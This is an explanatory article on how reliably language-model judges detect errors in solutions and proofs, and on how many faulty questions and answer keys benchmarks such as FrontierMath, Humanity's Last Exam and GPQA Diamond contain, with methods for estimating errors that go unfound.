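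The reply doesn't apply when a judge recalls a published answer, because recall gives it no method to use on a new question. So if the judge rarely relied on memory, its catch rate on GPQA Diamond Plus may be a fair guide to how well it screens new questions that it can solve. The catch rate is much weaker evidence about questions that the judge can't solve.

### How judges go about it

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and 14 smaller open models on 12 benchmarks. There were 2,347 questions on mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 on reasoning, with GPQA Diamond in the reasoning group. Each model answered every question 64 times, then judged a sample of solutions from all 15 models without seeing the answer key. They measured a question's difficulty by how often the models got it right.

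On harder questions, judges rejected more of the correct solutions, while their catch rates showed no clear trend. The judges' written reviews suggest why. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five colors of ball. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob returns either of the two balls that share a color, so the probability of that is 2/6, or 1/3. When GPT-4o reviewed a correct solution, it agreed that two of the six possible outcomes were favorable, but then gave 1/5 as the right answer and rejected the solution for not matching it.

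To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's reviews of 5,000 correct solutions at each level of difficulty. GPT-4.1-mini looked for signs that GPT-4o had worked out its own answer, and then for mistakes in that work. On hard questions, 39.1% of the wrong rejections contained such a mistake.

The 39.1% leaves out every review in which GPT-4o's own solution was right, so it is not the share of all reviews in which GPT-4o solved the question. GPT-4.1-mini was also told to count partial and implicit solutions, including statements about what is true in the problem, so some of the 39.1% may be ordinary mistakes in checking a step. In a separate comparison on 181 mathematics problems, GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens (word fragments) per review and 482 to solve a problem. A typical review was therefore too short to contain a full solution of the usual length,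 though it could contain part of one.

Other results indicate that judges do read the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. A judge that only compared final answers would probably catch similar shares of both, unless the stronger solver's wrong answers often matched its own. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. One solution stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, later counted the same case as even, and concluded that the sum of two primes drawn from the first six is certain to be even. A reader can reject this solution because of the contradiction, without knowing that the correct probability is 13/18.

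Models that are better at solving questions are usually better at judging solutions too. For questions of medium difficulty, the correlation between the two abilities was above 0.9. But on the easiest mathematics problems, the balanced accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B as judges differed by about 10 percentage points, even though both models answered nearly every problem correctly. The study counts a solution as correct whenever its final answer is correct, but being able to solve the problems evidently didn't make the two models equally good judges.

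On the hardest reasoning questions, judges did worse than chance. A judge that checks steps badly would normally score near 50%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores to judges relying on their own wrong answers. A judge that answers every four-choice question wrongly and accepts only solutions that match its own answers rejects every correct solution and accepts a third of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 33%. Another possible explanation is that weak models sometimes guess the right answer to a hard question. If a judge correctly rejects such a solution for its bad reasoning, the rejection still counts as a false alarm in the study.

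*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found similar exceptions on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. With a simple prompt, o3 answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but judged answers more accurately. Accuracy is a poor measure here, though. The published rates imply that only 65 of the 500 answers in the main sample were right, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 87%, higher than any judge in the comparison.

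### Judges that share the solver's mistakes

A judge that solves the question itself is likely to miss errors in a solution written by another copy of the same model. The two copies are likely to make the same mistake, and the judge will then accept the wrong answer because it matches its own.

Lu and colleagues compared how well models judge their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. They tested 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters from seven families, counting versions before and after instruction training as separate families. The nine datasets ranged from GPQA and school mathematics to Sudoku and matrix multiplication. For each pair of solver and judge, they measured accuracy, precision, F1, false positive and false negative rates, and verifier gain. Verifier gain is the improvement from keeping only the solutions that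 the judge accepts.

Verifier gain was largest when the judge and solver came from different model families and smallest when a model judged itself. It also fell as the two models' answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving problems were not better at improving their own work.

One possible reason is that recent models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' output for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. These rates describe solvers, so they don't measure how often a judge solves the question. A phrase like "wait" is also weak evidence that a model checked anything.

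Gains were also consistently higher on mathematical and logical tasks than on the others. That fits the idea that some answers are easy to check directly. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, but checking a fact about an obscure enzyme mostly requires already knowing it.

The advantage of an outside judge may be smaller on GPQA Diamond Plus. In the study by Lu and colleagues, solvers reached their wrong answers on their own. The model that drafted the GPQA errors had instructions to argue for a wrong choice and might otherwise have chosen the right one, so a judge from the same family wouldn't necessarily make the same mistake.

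### When comparing answers is difficult

Comparing two answers on a multiple-choice test only means comparing two letters, but comparing open answers can itself require mathematics. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that had the reference answer and only had to decide whether a model's final answer was equivalent to it.

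Omni-MATH-2 is a revision of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician with PhD-level training went through the problems twice, repairing some and tagging those that no judge could mark against a short answer, such as requests for a proof. This left a clean subset of 4,181 problems. Five models answered them, and two judges, Omni-Judge (from the original benchmark) and GPT-5 mini, marked the answers.

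Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. After they excluded cases where the problem or its reference answer was defective, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. Its usual mistake was to treat equal expressions as different or different ones as equal. For one problem, the reference answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The two are equal for every n. Omni-Judge marked the answer wrong because the rounding didn't appear in the reference, while GPT-5 mini correctly found them equal.

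The 96.4% applies only to answers on which the judges disagreed. They agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers, so Omni-Judge was wrong on roughly 7% of all GPT-5's answers, plus any that both judges marked wrongly. Even so, changing the judge moved Gemini 3 Pro to first place among the five models and changed one model's score on the hardest problems by 12 percentage points.

A judge that checks a solution by solving the question itself must also be able to compare its answer with the solution's. GPQA requires only the solving, because multiple-choice answers can be compared at a glance. The short answers in *TheoremQA* are nearly as easy to compare.

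### Proofs have no final answer to compare

A proof avoids much of the problem, because the question already contains the conclusion. Sound and flawed proofs end in the same line, and a judge has to find some fault with the argument. (A judge could still compare the proof with one it remembers or works out itself.)

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, added errors to reference solutions for the six problems of the 2025 United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), whose marking schemes award up to 7 points. For each new solution, they picked a target grade at random and inserted errors that should lower the score to that grade. A mistake in a fundamental step could lose points under several headings, because later parts depended on it.

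The resulting dataset, Trojan-Bench, has 48 solutions. Logical gaps were the most common type of error (27 cases), followed by misapplied theorems (18) and conceptual errors (12). Two experts graded the solutions independently. Their grades matched 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

The main measure is *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and weights each disagreement by the square of its size. The experts scored 0.76 against each other. No model given only the problem and the solution scored above 0.53 against the experts' grades. Kappa here measures how well a judge assigns partial credit. A judge could spot every error and still score badly by deducting too much, so these results can't be converted into the share of errors a judge catches.

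The researchers also made a larger synthetic set, in which Claude Opus 4.6 inserted the errors and revised them until they passed its own critique. The judges' agreement with the intended grades averaged 0.07 higher on the 48 synthetic solutions to the same USAMO problems than on the human-made set, so the human-made errors were apparently harder to grade.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used natural errors instead. Five models attempted 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses in ten fields, including analysis, algebra and graph theory. They produced more than 1,300 proofs, which 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, and the experts passed 67.7% of them.

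Seven models then judged the same proofs. The published pass rates also imply the false-alarm rates of GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick:

| Judge | Proofs passed | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 62.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 60.4% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 25.2% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' overall pass rate, but only because its wrong passes and wrong fails partly canceled out. It passed almost 40% of the proofs that the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the best of the seven judges, passed 38%. Some of these misses may be excusable, since a proof that experts scored at 0.75 counts as a failure. Both rates are still far above the 1% that a judge with GPT-6 Astra's GPQA score could achieve on GPQA Diamond Plus by comparing answer letters. Newer judges would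 probably do better on the proofs, though.

The judges' mistakes depended on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 higher than the experts' on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, several judges gave lower scores than the experts did, perhaps because they penalized proofs for omitting routine steps that a specialist would leave out. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, which suggests that appearance influenced their scoring. GPT-5.2 Pro didn't show this pattern.

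### What a reference solution changes

A judge that can't solve a problem might still be able to check a proof against a correct solution. Trojan-Bench tests this by having models grade the same proofs with and without the reference solution and marking scheme. The table shows the average agreement between single grading attempts and the experts' grades.

| Judge | With reference and scheme | Without |
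|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (with extended reasoning) | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.18 |

When each model graded a solution 16 times and its most frequent grade counted, the extra material raised agreement by 0.06 on average. No model's agreement reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education. The material helped the stronger judges in the table and made the others worse. Ospanov and colleagues looked at some of the failures and found that smaller models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

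Another cause may be how the dataset was built. Each flawed proof is an altered copy of the reference, so most of it matches almost word for word. A judge that detects the resemblance but misses the alteration will grade the proof too high. The direction of the errors fits this explanation. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded the proofs 2.1 points too high on average when it had the reference, and 2.5 points too low when it didn't.

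How the judge uses the material also matters. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defense of each grade from 0 to 7, then rate how fair each grade was, with more attempts for grades that looked promising or that it had rarely tried. Compared with ordinary majority voting, this raised agreement from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models had the reference and scheme under either method, so they had been using them poorly with majority voting.

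Trojan-Bench always supplies the reference and the scheme together, so the effect of either one alone is unknown. The scheme also specifies how many points to deduct for each omission, which helps a judge match the experts' grades without helping it find errors.

Gonzalez and colleagues varied only the marking instructions. One version allowed anything an expert would accept, and the other penalized using advanced theorems that a student on the course would have to derive. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' was 0.69 with the first version and 0.67 with the second. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that detailed instructions have little effect on a judge's standards. But the experts graded only by the first version, so the second correlation compares scores given under different instructions. Every judge also had a rubric, so the experiment can't show what happens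 without one.

A reference can also mislead a judge. One problem in Omni-MATH asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs, but m = 9 and n = 2 also work, because mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85, which is 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave a complete answer, but GPT-5 mini, which was told to treat the reference as correct, marked it wrong.

### Separating checking from solving

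The most direct control is a flawed solution that ends in the right answer, because a judge can't reject it just by comparing answers. In the earlier test on 720 mathematics solutions, judges almost never caught an error that left the answer correct. This is some of the strongest evidence that detection scores depend on the final answer.

Solutions that contain an error but still reach the correct answer are harder to make, because most false steps change the result. The test builder must also choose errors that matter to the argument, since a judge may reasonably overlook a slip that doesn't affect it.

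Researchers can also split a judge's results by whether it can solve the question. They would ask the judge each question several times without showing it a solution, then calculate the catch rate and false-alarm rate separately for the questions it usually gets right and those it usually gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Michael Krumdick and others that found judges' performance changes significantly between these two groups. If a judge can still tell flawed solutions from correct ones when it can't answer the question, it must be doing something other than comparing them with its own answer.

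On GPQA Diamond Plus, comparing a judge's catch rate on questions it answers correctly with its catch rate on questions it gets wrong works only for weaker judges. A model that answers 96% of the questions correctly leaves only about seven of the 191 pairs in the second group, too few to estimate a catch rate. The questions it gets wrong are also likely to have solutions that are harder to follow, so a lower catch rate on them wouldn't be due entirely to not knowing the answer. A judge that guesses among four choices will sometimes be right, so it needs several attempts at each question.

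Another option is to hide the final answer. Deleting the last line isn't enough, because the result often appears earlier. Step 4 of the flawed electron solution, for example, already contains the amplitude of 1. It would be better to cut the solution off just before or just after the first error and ask the judge whether everything so far is correct. The question would also have to omit its answer choices. The judge could still solve the problem and compare intermediate results, but it would have to read the steps to do so.

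None of these controls completely rules out memory, since a judge may remember an expert's whole explanation as well as the answer. The same problem affects proofs. MathArena had already published the USAMO problems with reference solutions and marking schemes, and several of the judges in Trojan-Bench date from 2026. Gonzalez and colleagues searched for published solutions to their problems and found them for 88 of the 214 they could classify. The models' proofs scored only 0.017 higher on those 88. This is reassuring about the models that wrote the proofs, but the same comparison for the judges would be more relevant here.

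A small change to a question can expose a judge's reliance on memory. If the first device in the electron question is tilted by 45° instead of 60°, the correct answer becomes 3/4, or choice C. A judge relying on the memorized answer, A, would reject a correct solution to the new version. Writing entirely new questions is safer but much more expensive, and the added safety lasts only until someone releases the dataset.

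Nie and colleagues use questions that appear to have no published answers. From about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, they chose 500 that had gone at least two years without an answer and had attracted many readers and votes. Models proposed answers, and only those that passed a series of automated checks went to people. The checks tested whether each answer addressed the question, was factually and logically sound, and was correct overall.

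The researchers first tried the checks on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, for which they had an answer key. According to the published figures, o3 caught about 55% of the wrong answers with a simple prompt and 89% with the full series of checks, but its false-alarm rate rose from 22% to 66%. Most of the change came from o3 flagging more answers, both correct and wrong.

Of the unsolved questions, 144 had answers that passed the checks. People could evaluate the answers to 91 of these and found 10 to be correct. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the checks had missed. The low success rate is partly because the questions are hard, so very few of the proposed answers can have been right. Because people concentrated on answers that had passed, we can't tell from the study what share of the wrong answers the checks caught.

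## Errors that experts left in the answers

GPT-5 lost a mark on an Omni-MATH problem because the reference answer contained a natural error. Natural errors also make the scores of a seeded test less reliable, because a judge that flags one is counted as raising a false alarm. But they are the kind of mistake that seeded errors are meant to imitate, since an expert made them unintentionally and other experts missed them. Benchmark makers have begun to use models to look for them, and the largest published case is FrontierMath.

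### FrontierMath, from 5% to 42%

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that after the initial vetting, second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. They considered this comparable to the error rate in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and planned more reviews and larger rewards for reporting errors.

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* raised the estimated share of faulty problems in the original release slightly, to 7%. This figure includes fatally ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faults in the programs that check answers. At that point Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but it used a cautious 10% in its calculations.

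The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists more faults found in January 2026. One research-level problem had a faulty grader, and five model configurations gained credit once Epoch AI fixed it. Another problem had a mistake in the question. The test had 48 problems, so each was worth about two percentage points.

Epoch AI then started an AI-assisted review of the whole benchmark. In a notice dated May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review.

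Version 2 came out on June 12. The table combines the counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) with the size of the old version. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 is research mathematics.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
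| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Errors were about as common in Tier 4 as in the easier tiers, but Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems and only 5 of the other 128 faulty problems. Perhaps the research-level problems were harder to repair, or fewer people could repair them.

The share of the AI's flags that were false is unknown. The May notice mentions the human review that was to follow, and the June changelog counts corrections and removals, but neither explains how reviewers confirmed a flag or how many flags they rejected. The published numbers do allow a rough estimate of what the first flags missed. The May flags covered a third of the 350 problems, or about 117, and version 2 dealt with 147. Even if every May flag was right, at least 30 faulty problems had not been flagged. If only just over half were right, which is the least that "most" can mean, about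 88 had not been flagged. The May flags thus caught between about 40% and 80% of the faulty problems that Epoch AI had dealt with a month later. These limits are loose, because the review was still going on in May and the notice counted only errors judged fatal.

The first estimate, 5%, came from a random sample, which is normally the right way to estimate an error rate. But random sampling only ensures that the problems are typical. It does nothing about the errors that reviewers overlook. If reviewers raise no false objections, then:

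measured error rate = true error rate × reviewers' catch rate

If the true error rate was 42% and the measured rate was 5%, the second reviewers would have caught about one faulty problem in eight. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI added problems after 2024 and may have changed its standard for corrections, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap between the two rates. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, which may explain why reviewers missed them. A reviewer who follows the author's solution can agree with its approach and still miss a dropped case or a wrong constant, and recalculating everything can take days.

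### Unsolved problems and broken ones

In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI tried to find out how much of FrontierMath the models of the time could solve. Across all the runs it had on file, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%, at least once. Epoch AI guessed that running those models repeatedly would never get past 70%. Of the remaining 30%, it allowed 10 percentage points for faulty problems and concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably sound but out of reach.

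With the later error rate of 43%, the same subtraction gives a negative number, so the analysis no longer supports the conclusion that a fifth of the problems were sound but too hard. Either the 70% limit was too high, or models had been matching the answer key on some problems that later needed correction. The second is quite possible, because a model can sometimes guess the intended meaning of a badly worded question.

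Epoch AI had also picked ten unsolved problems at random and run GPT-5 on each 100 more times. GPT-5 solved none of them. Epoch AI reasonably concluded that more attempts would not uncover many more solvable problems. But a wrong answer key could produce the same result, because GPT-5 would be marked wrong even if it gave the correct answer every time.

The statement of one public problem contained an error. Several models answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as printed, but they got no credit because the key held the answer to the problem the author had intended.

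When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong. FrontierMath's answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, which Besiroglu and colleagues designed to leave less than a 1% chance of a correct guess. If several models independently arrive at the same twelve-digit number and the key has another, their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. The models might all have made the same mistake, so an expert still has to check. But the benchmark's owner can find such cases just by comparing answers they already have.

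After the corrections, Epoch AI found that all the scores were higher and the ranking of models was similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. A model almost never matches a wrong key by luck on these problems, so with scores this high, at most about 13% of the keys in Tiers 1–3 and 12% in Tier 4 can still be wrong. More could be wrong if reviewers took incorrect answers from a model, because other models might well give the same answers. Having an expert derive each corrected answer independently removes that risk.

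### Humanity's Last Exam

Most of the errors in FrontierMath were oversights by the authors. Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that models could answer, and this filter let through questions with wrong answer keys more easily than questions with correct ones.

Suppose that contributors submit 2,000 questions, 100 of which (5%) have a wrong key, and that the models fail 15% of the sound questions and 95% of the faulty ones. Then 285 sound questions and 95 faulty ones get through, so the share with a wrong key rises from 5% to 25%, and human reviewers have to find the faulty ones. The starting numbers are invented, but the resulting share of submissions that get through, 19%, is close to the real one (13,000 of 70,000).

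In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for scientific research, checked chemistry and biology questions from the exam against the published literature and concluded that it contradicted about 29% of the answers. In response, the exam's makers had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and those experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The two reviews covered different selections of questions, and an expert may accept an answer that some published paper contradicts, so the gap between the figures doesn't necessarily mean that the reviews disagreed about particular questions. Neither figure applies to the exam as a whole, in which mathematics is the largest subject.

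A later project reviewed all 2,500 questions. Experts, with models as a cross-check, first decided whether each question and its final answer were valid, and they approved 668 (27%). They judged many others flawed but fixable. For these, two experts worked on repairs independently, a model checked the results for consistency, and another expert made the final decision. This produced 1,143 revised questions (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) are uncertain, so they can't be counted as either sound or wrong.

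The 46% is much higher than the other two figures, partly because it has a wider scope. A question can need revision because its wording is ambiguous, even when the intended answer is right. Similarly, the revision of Omni-MATH changed 647 of 4,428 problems (14.6%), but some of the edits only repaired typesetting that wouldn't display properly.

The highest figure comes from physics. In a September 2026 audit, reviewers traced 86 of 98 rejected questions (88%) to faults in the benchmark rather than in the model's work. However, they reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. A strong model answers most sound questions correctly at least once, so the ones it always fails are disproportionately those with wrong answer keys or very hard problems. The result is good evidence that experts should review a strong model's consistent failures, but it is almost no use for estimating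 how many of the exam's physics questions are faulty, because the reviewers didn't see the questions that the model sometimes got right.

### GPQA and tolerable mistakes

GPQA Diamond seems to have fewer errors, partly because experts had validated its questions. When Recchia and colleagues built GPQA Diamond Plus, they set aside 7 of Diamond's 198 questions (3.5%). They also changed the answer choices of 19 (10%), though they may have made some of those changes to suit a seeded error.

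The best scores support the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra misses about seven of the 198 questions, and a model that works out the true answer is marked wrong whenever the key is wrong. These may not be the same seven questions that Recchia and colleagues set aside. The inference is weaker here than for FrontierMath because GPQA's answers have been public for years, and a model that has memorized the key will repeat the key's mistakes.

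*Item-response analysis*, a method from educational testing, looks for bad questions without anybody reading them. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimates the chance of a correct answer as:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a is the question's *discrimination*. It is normally positive, because better models are more likely to answer correctly, and negative when better models do worse. A wrong key has this effect, because strong models choose the true answer and get no credit, while weak models sometimes choose the recorded one. But a correctly keyed question produces the same statistics if strong models all make the same plausible mistake. If every model fails a question, there is no pattern to analyze, so the method doesn't help with the hardest questions.

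David Rein, who led the work on GPQA, asked in the title of an essay, "Can good benchmarks contain mistakes?" They can if the goal is to rank models. If 4% of the keys are wrong and models never match a wrong key, true scores of 50% and 60% become 48% and 57.6%, and the order stays the same. Requiring perfect keys would also mean dropping many of the hardest questions, where experts are most likely to make mistakes, and these are the questions that matter for work beyond a lay reader's understanding. Mistakes become a serious problem when the differences of interest are as small as the error rate, as is now true of the top scores on GPQA Diamond and is becoming true of the false-alarm rates of good judges.

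The audits differ so much in design that their percentages can't be ranked:

| Benchmark | How the questions were selected for review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2024 | Random subsample | About 5% with errors |
| FrontierMath, 2026 | AI-assisted review of all 350 | 42% corrected or removed |
| Humanity's Last Exam, FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | About 29% contradicted by the literature |
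| Humanity's Last Exam, its makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with about 18% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, full revision | All 2,500 | 27% approved, 46% revised, 28% uncertain |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | Only questions the model always failed | 86 of 98 rejections due to the benchmark |
| GPQA Diamond | All 198, while building a judge test | 3.5% set aside |
| Omni-MATH | All 4,428 | 14.6% edited |

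### Errors that nobody flagged

In a typical AI-assisted audit, a model flags suspicious questions and experts examine only those. Suppose the model flags 100 of a benchmark's 400 questions and experts confirm errors in 80 of them. Its precision is 80%, but its catch rate is unknown because nobody has examined the other 300 questions. The model caught every error if those questions contain none, but only half of the errors if they contain 80.

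The direct remedy is to have experts also examine a random sample of the unflagged questions. If they read 60 of the 300 and find 6 errors, then about 10% of the unflagged questions are faulty, which means roughly 30 missed errors and a catch rate of 80 ÷ 110, or 73%. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 6 errors. A 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged questions that are faulty runs from about 5% to 20%, so the catch rate could be between 57% and 85%. Even if the experts found no errors in the 60, there could still be up to about 15 among the 300.

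Experts should get the flagged and unflagged questions mixed together, without the model's comments. Someone who knows that the model flagged a question will look harder for a fault, and may give up sooner on a question it didn't flag. Even a blind review can't reveal errors that the experts overlook, which was also a weakness of FrontierMath's first estimate. Reading 60 more FrontierMath problems properly would also take weeks of specialists' time, most of it spent on problems with nothing wrong.

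*Capture-recapture* takes less work because it uses only errors that someone has already found. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch has tags, the first catch probably included about half of the fish in the lake.

For a benchmark, two judges take the place of the two catches. Suppose that judge A finds 40 real errors and judge B finds 30, with 24 in common. (Experts must first discard the false flags.) A found 24 of B's 30 errors, so its catch rate is about 80%, and its 40 errors are about 80% of the total:

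estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together, the judges found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 errors, which leaves about 4 that both missed. The standard error of the estimated total is about 3, but this measures only chance variation, and another source of uncertainty is much larger.

The calculation assumes that whether A finds an error has no bearing on whether B does, but some errors are easier for every judge to find. Suppose there are 40 blatant errors, of which each judge catches 90%, and 40 subtle ones, of which each catches 10%. Each judge then finds 40 errors, and they have about 33 in common. The formula gives an estimate of about 49 errors, although there are 80. Errors that neither judge could notice don't affect the estimate.

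The estimate is therefore usually too low, and it gets lower the more alike the two judges are. Running the same model twice is the worst choice. For example, the eight runs of Kong and colleagues' proof checker often passed the same invalid proofs. Two models from different companies are better, and a model paired with a human expert is probably better still. The estimate can also be too high if one judge is good at algebra and the other at spotting ambiguous wording, because they then find fewer of the same errors than chance would predict.

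Researchers have to decide what counts as the same error. If one reviewer objects to a question's wording and another to its answer key, they have found the same faulty question but two different errors. Researchers can count either faulty questions or individual errors, provided they use the same unit throughout.

Errors that people reported before an audit can serve as the first catch. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, or about six of the 290 it was studying. If the AI-assisted review had started without knowledge of those six, the share of them it flagged would have been a test of its catch rate. Six errors would have made it a weak test, because a judge that catches only 61% of errors would still have a 5% chance of finding all six.

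### Wrong labels in a seeded test

Suppose a seeded test includes 200 expert solutions labeled correct, and 10 of them contain natural errors. A judge flags 9 of those 10 and 11 of the other 190. Its measured false-alarm rate is 20 ÷ 200, or 10%. Its true rate is 11 ÷ 190, or 5.8%, because 9 of its 20 flags were correct.

In general, if e is the share of "correct" solutions that are really flawed and c is the judge's catch rate on them, then:

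true false-alarm rate = (measured rate − e × c) ÷ (1 − e)

In the example, the false-alarm rate is (0.10 − 0.05 × 0.9) ÷ 0.95, or 5.8% again. If 5% of answers contain errors, a judge with a catch rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would be right in a third of its flags. With a false-alarm rate of 5.8%, it would be right in 46%.

Wrong labels can also put judges in the wrong order. Suppose a second judge flags 3 of the 10 mislabeled solutions and 14 of the 190 sound ones. Its measured false-alarm rate is 8.5%, which looks better than the first judge's 10%, but its true rate is 7.4%, which is worse than the first judge's 5.8%. The first judge has the higher measured rate because it flagged more of the mislabeled solutions. On this test, a perfect judge would have a measured rate of 5%, and a judge that flagged nothing would have a rate of zero.

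Correcting wrong labels barely changes the false-alarm rates of older models. o3-mini flagged 85 of the 191 solutions labeled correct in GPQA Diamond Plus. Even if ten of those flags were right, its false-alarm rate would drop only from 44.5% to 41.4%. But for a judge with a measured rate of 4%, a handful of wrong labels could account for every false alarm.

Wrong answer keys in GPQA Diamond Plus distort the false-alarm rate more than the catch rate. When a key is wrong, the solution labeled correct is always flawed. The solution labeled flawed has a one in three chance of reaching the right answer, assuming that answer is among the other three choices and the drafting model picked its target at random. If it does reach the right answer, both labels are wrong, and a judge that assesses both solutions correctly is scored with a miss and a false alarm. Otherwise, both solutions are flawed and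 only one label is wrong.

Worked solutions can contain errors even when the answer key is correct. An audit that checks only questions and answers would miss the false equality in Recchia and colleagues' sample pair, for example, because no one disputes that solution's answer. The project that reviewed all of Humanity's Last Exam used contributors' reasoning in its first stage only to help judge whether the question and answer were consistent. The 3.5% figure for GPQA Diamond refers to faulty questions, so the share of its worked solutions with a false step could easily be higher.

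Test builders can fix most of this by having experts recheck only the solutions that a judge flagged despite the label "correct". In the first example, experts would read 20 solutions and uphold 9 objections. They would miss the tenth mislabeled solution and calculate the false-alarm rate as 11 ÷ 191, which is still 5.8%. The missed error affects the false-alarm rate far less than it would affect a catch rate.

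The review should cover every judge's flags, and the corrected labels should be used to score every judge. If experts read only the first judge's flags, a second judge that noticed an error the first had missed would still be marked as raising a false alarm. It also helps if experts look for errors themselves before they see the judge's argument. Otherwise, a fluent objection might persuade a tired reviewer that a sound solution is flawed, and the judge's false alarm would be counted as a correct detection.

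### Natural errors as test material

Once experts have confirmed and repaired a natural error, the old and new versions form a pair like a seeded one, except that the version with the error came first. Version 2 of FrontierMath has 135 such pairs. Epoch AI could show a judge one version at a time and count how often it flagged an error in the old versions and in the new ones. Outside researchers can't run this test because nearly all the problems are private. That privacy would also make the test valuable, since a judge is unlikely to have seen the corrections during training.

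Humanity's Last Exam may be more useful for testing judges on worked solutions, because a question with a wrong key often comes with its contributor's sincere argument for the wrong conclusion. The 1,143 revised questions far outnumber the 191 pairs in GPQA Diamond Plus, but researchers would first have to separate errors in reasoning from ambiguous wording and other faults in the question. They would also need an expert to mark the first error in each solution, since a repaired answer doesn't show where the old argument went wrong.

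A collection of experts' errors contains only those that somebody has found. If a model found most of them, the test is easy for that model and similar ones, and the errors that such models miss are absent. This would inflate a judge's catch rate on FrontierMath's 135 corrections. Researchers could reduce the bias by recording who first found each error, then scoring judges separately on the errors that people found without a model's help.

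A judge can also find a wrong answer key just by solving the question. That is enough for a benchmark's maintainers to start an investigation, but to test whether the judge can identify the error, one would still have to ask it for the faulty step.

One new benchmark tests whether models can identify errors, but the errors are in the questions rather than the answers. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* describes SOOHAK, a set of 439 problems that 64 mathematicians wrote from scratch. For 340 of them, the model has to find the answer. The other 99 contain contradictions, lack a necessary assumption or have no clear answer, and a model gets credit only for noticing the flaw and identifying it. The article describes these 99 as intentionally flawed but also reports that reviewers flagged them during quality control, so some flaws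 may be deliberate and others accidental.

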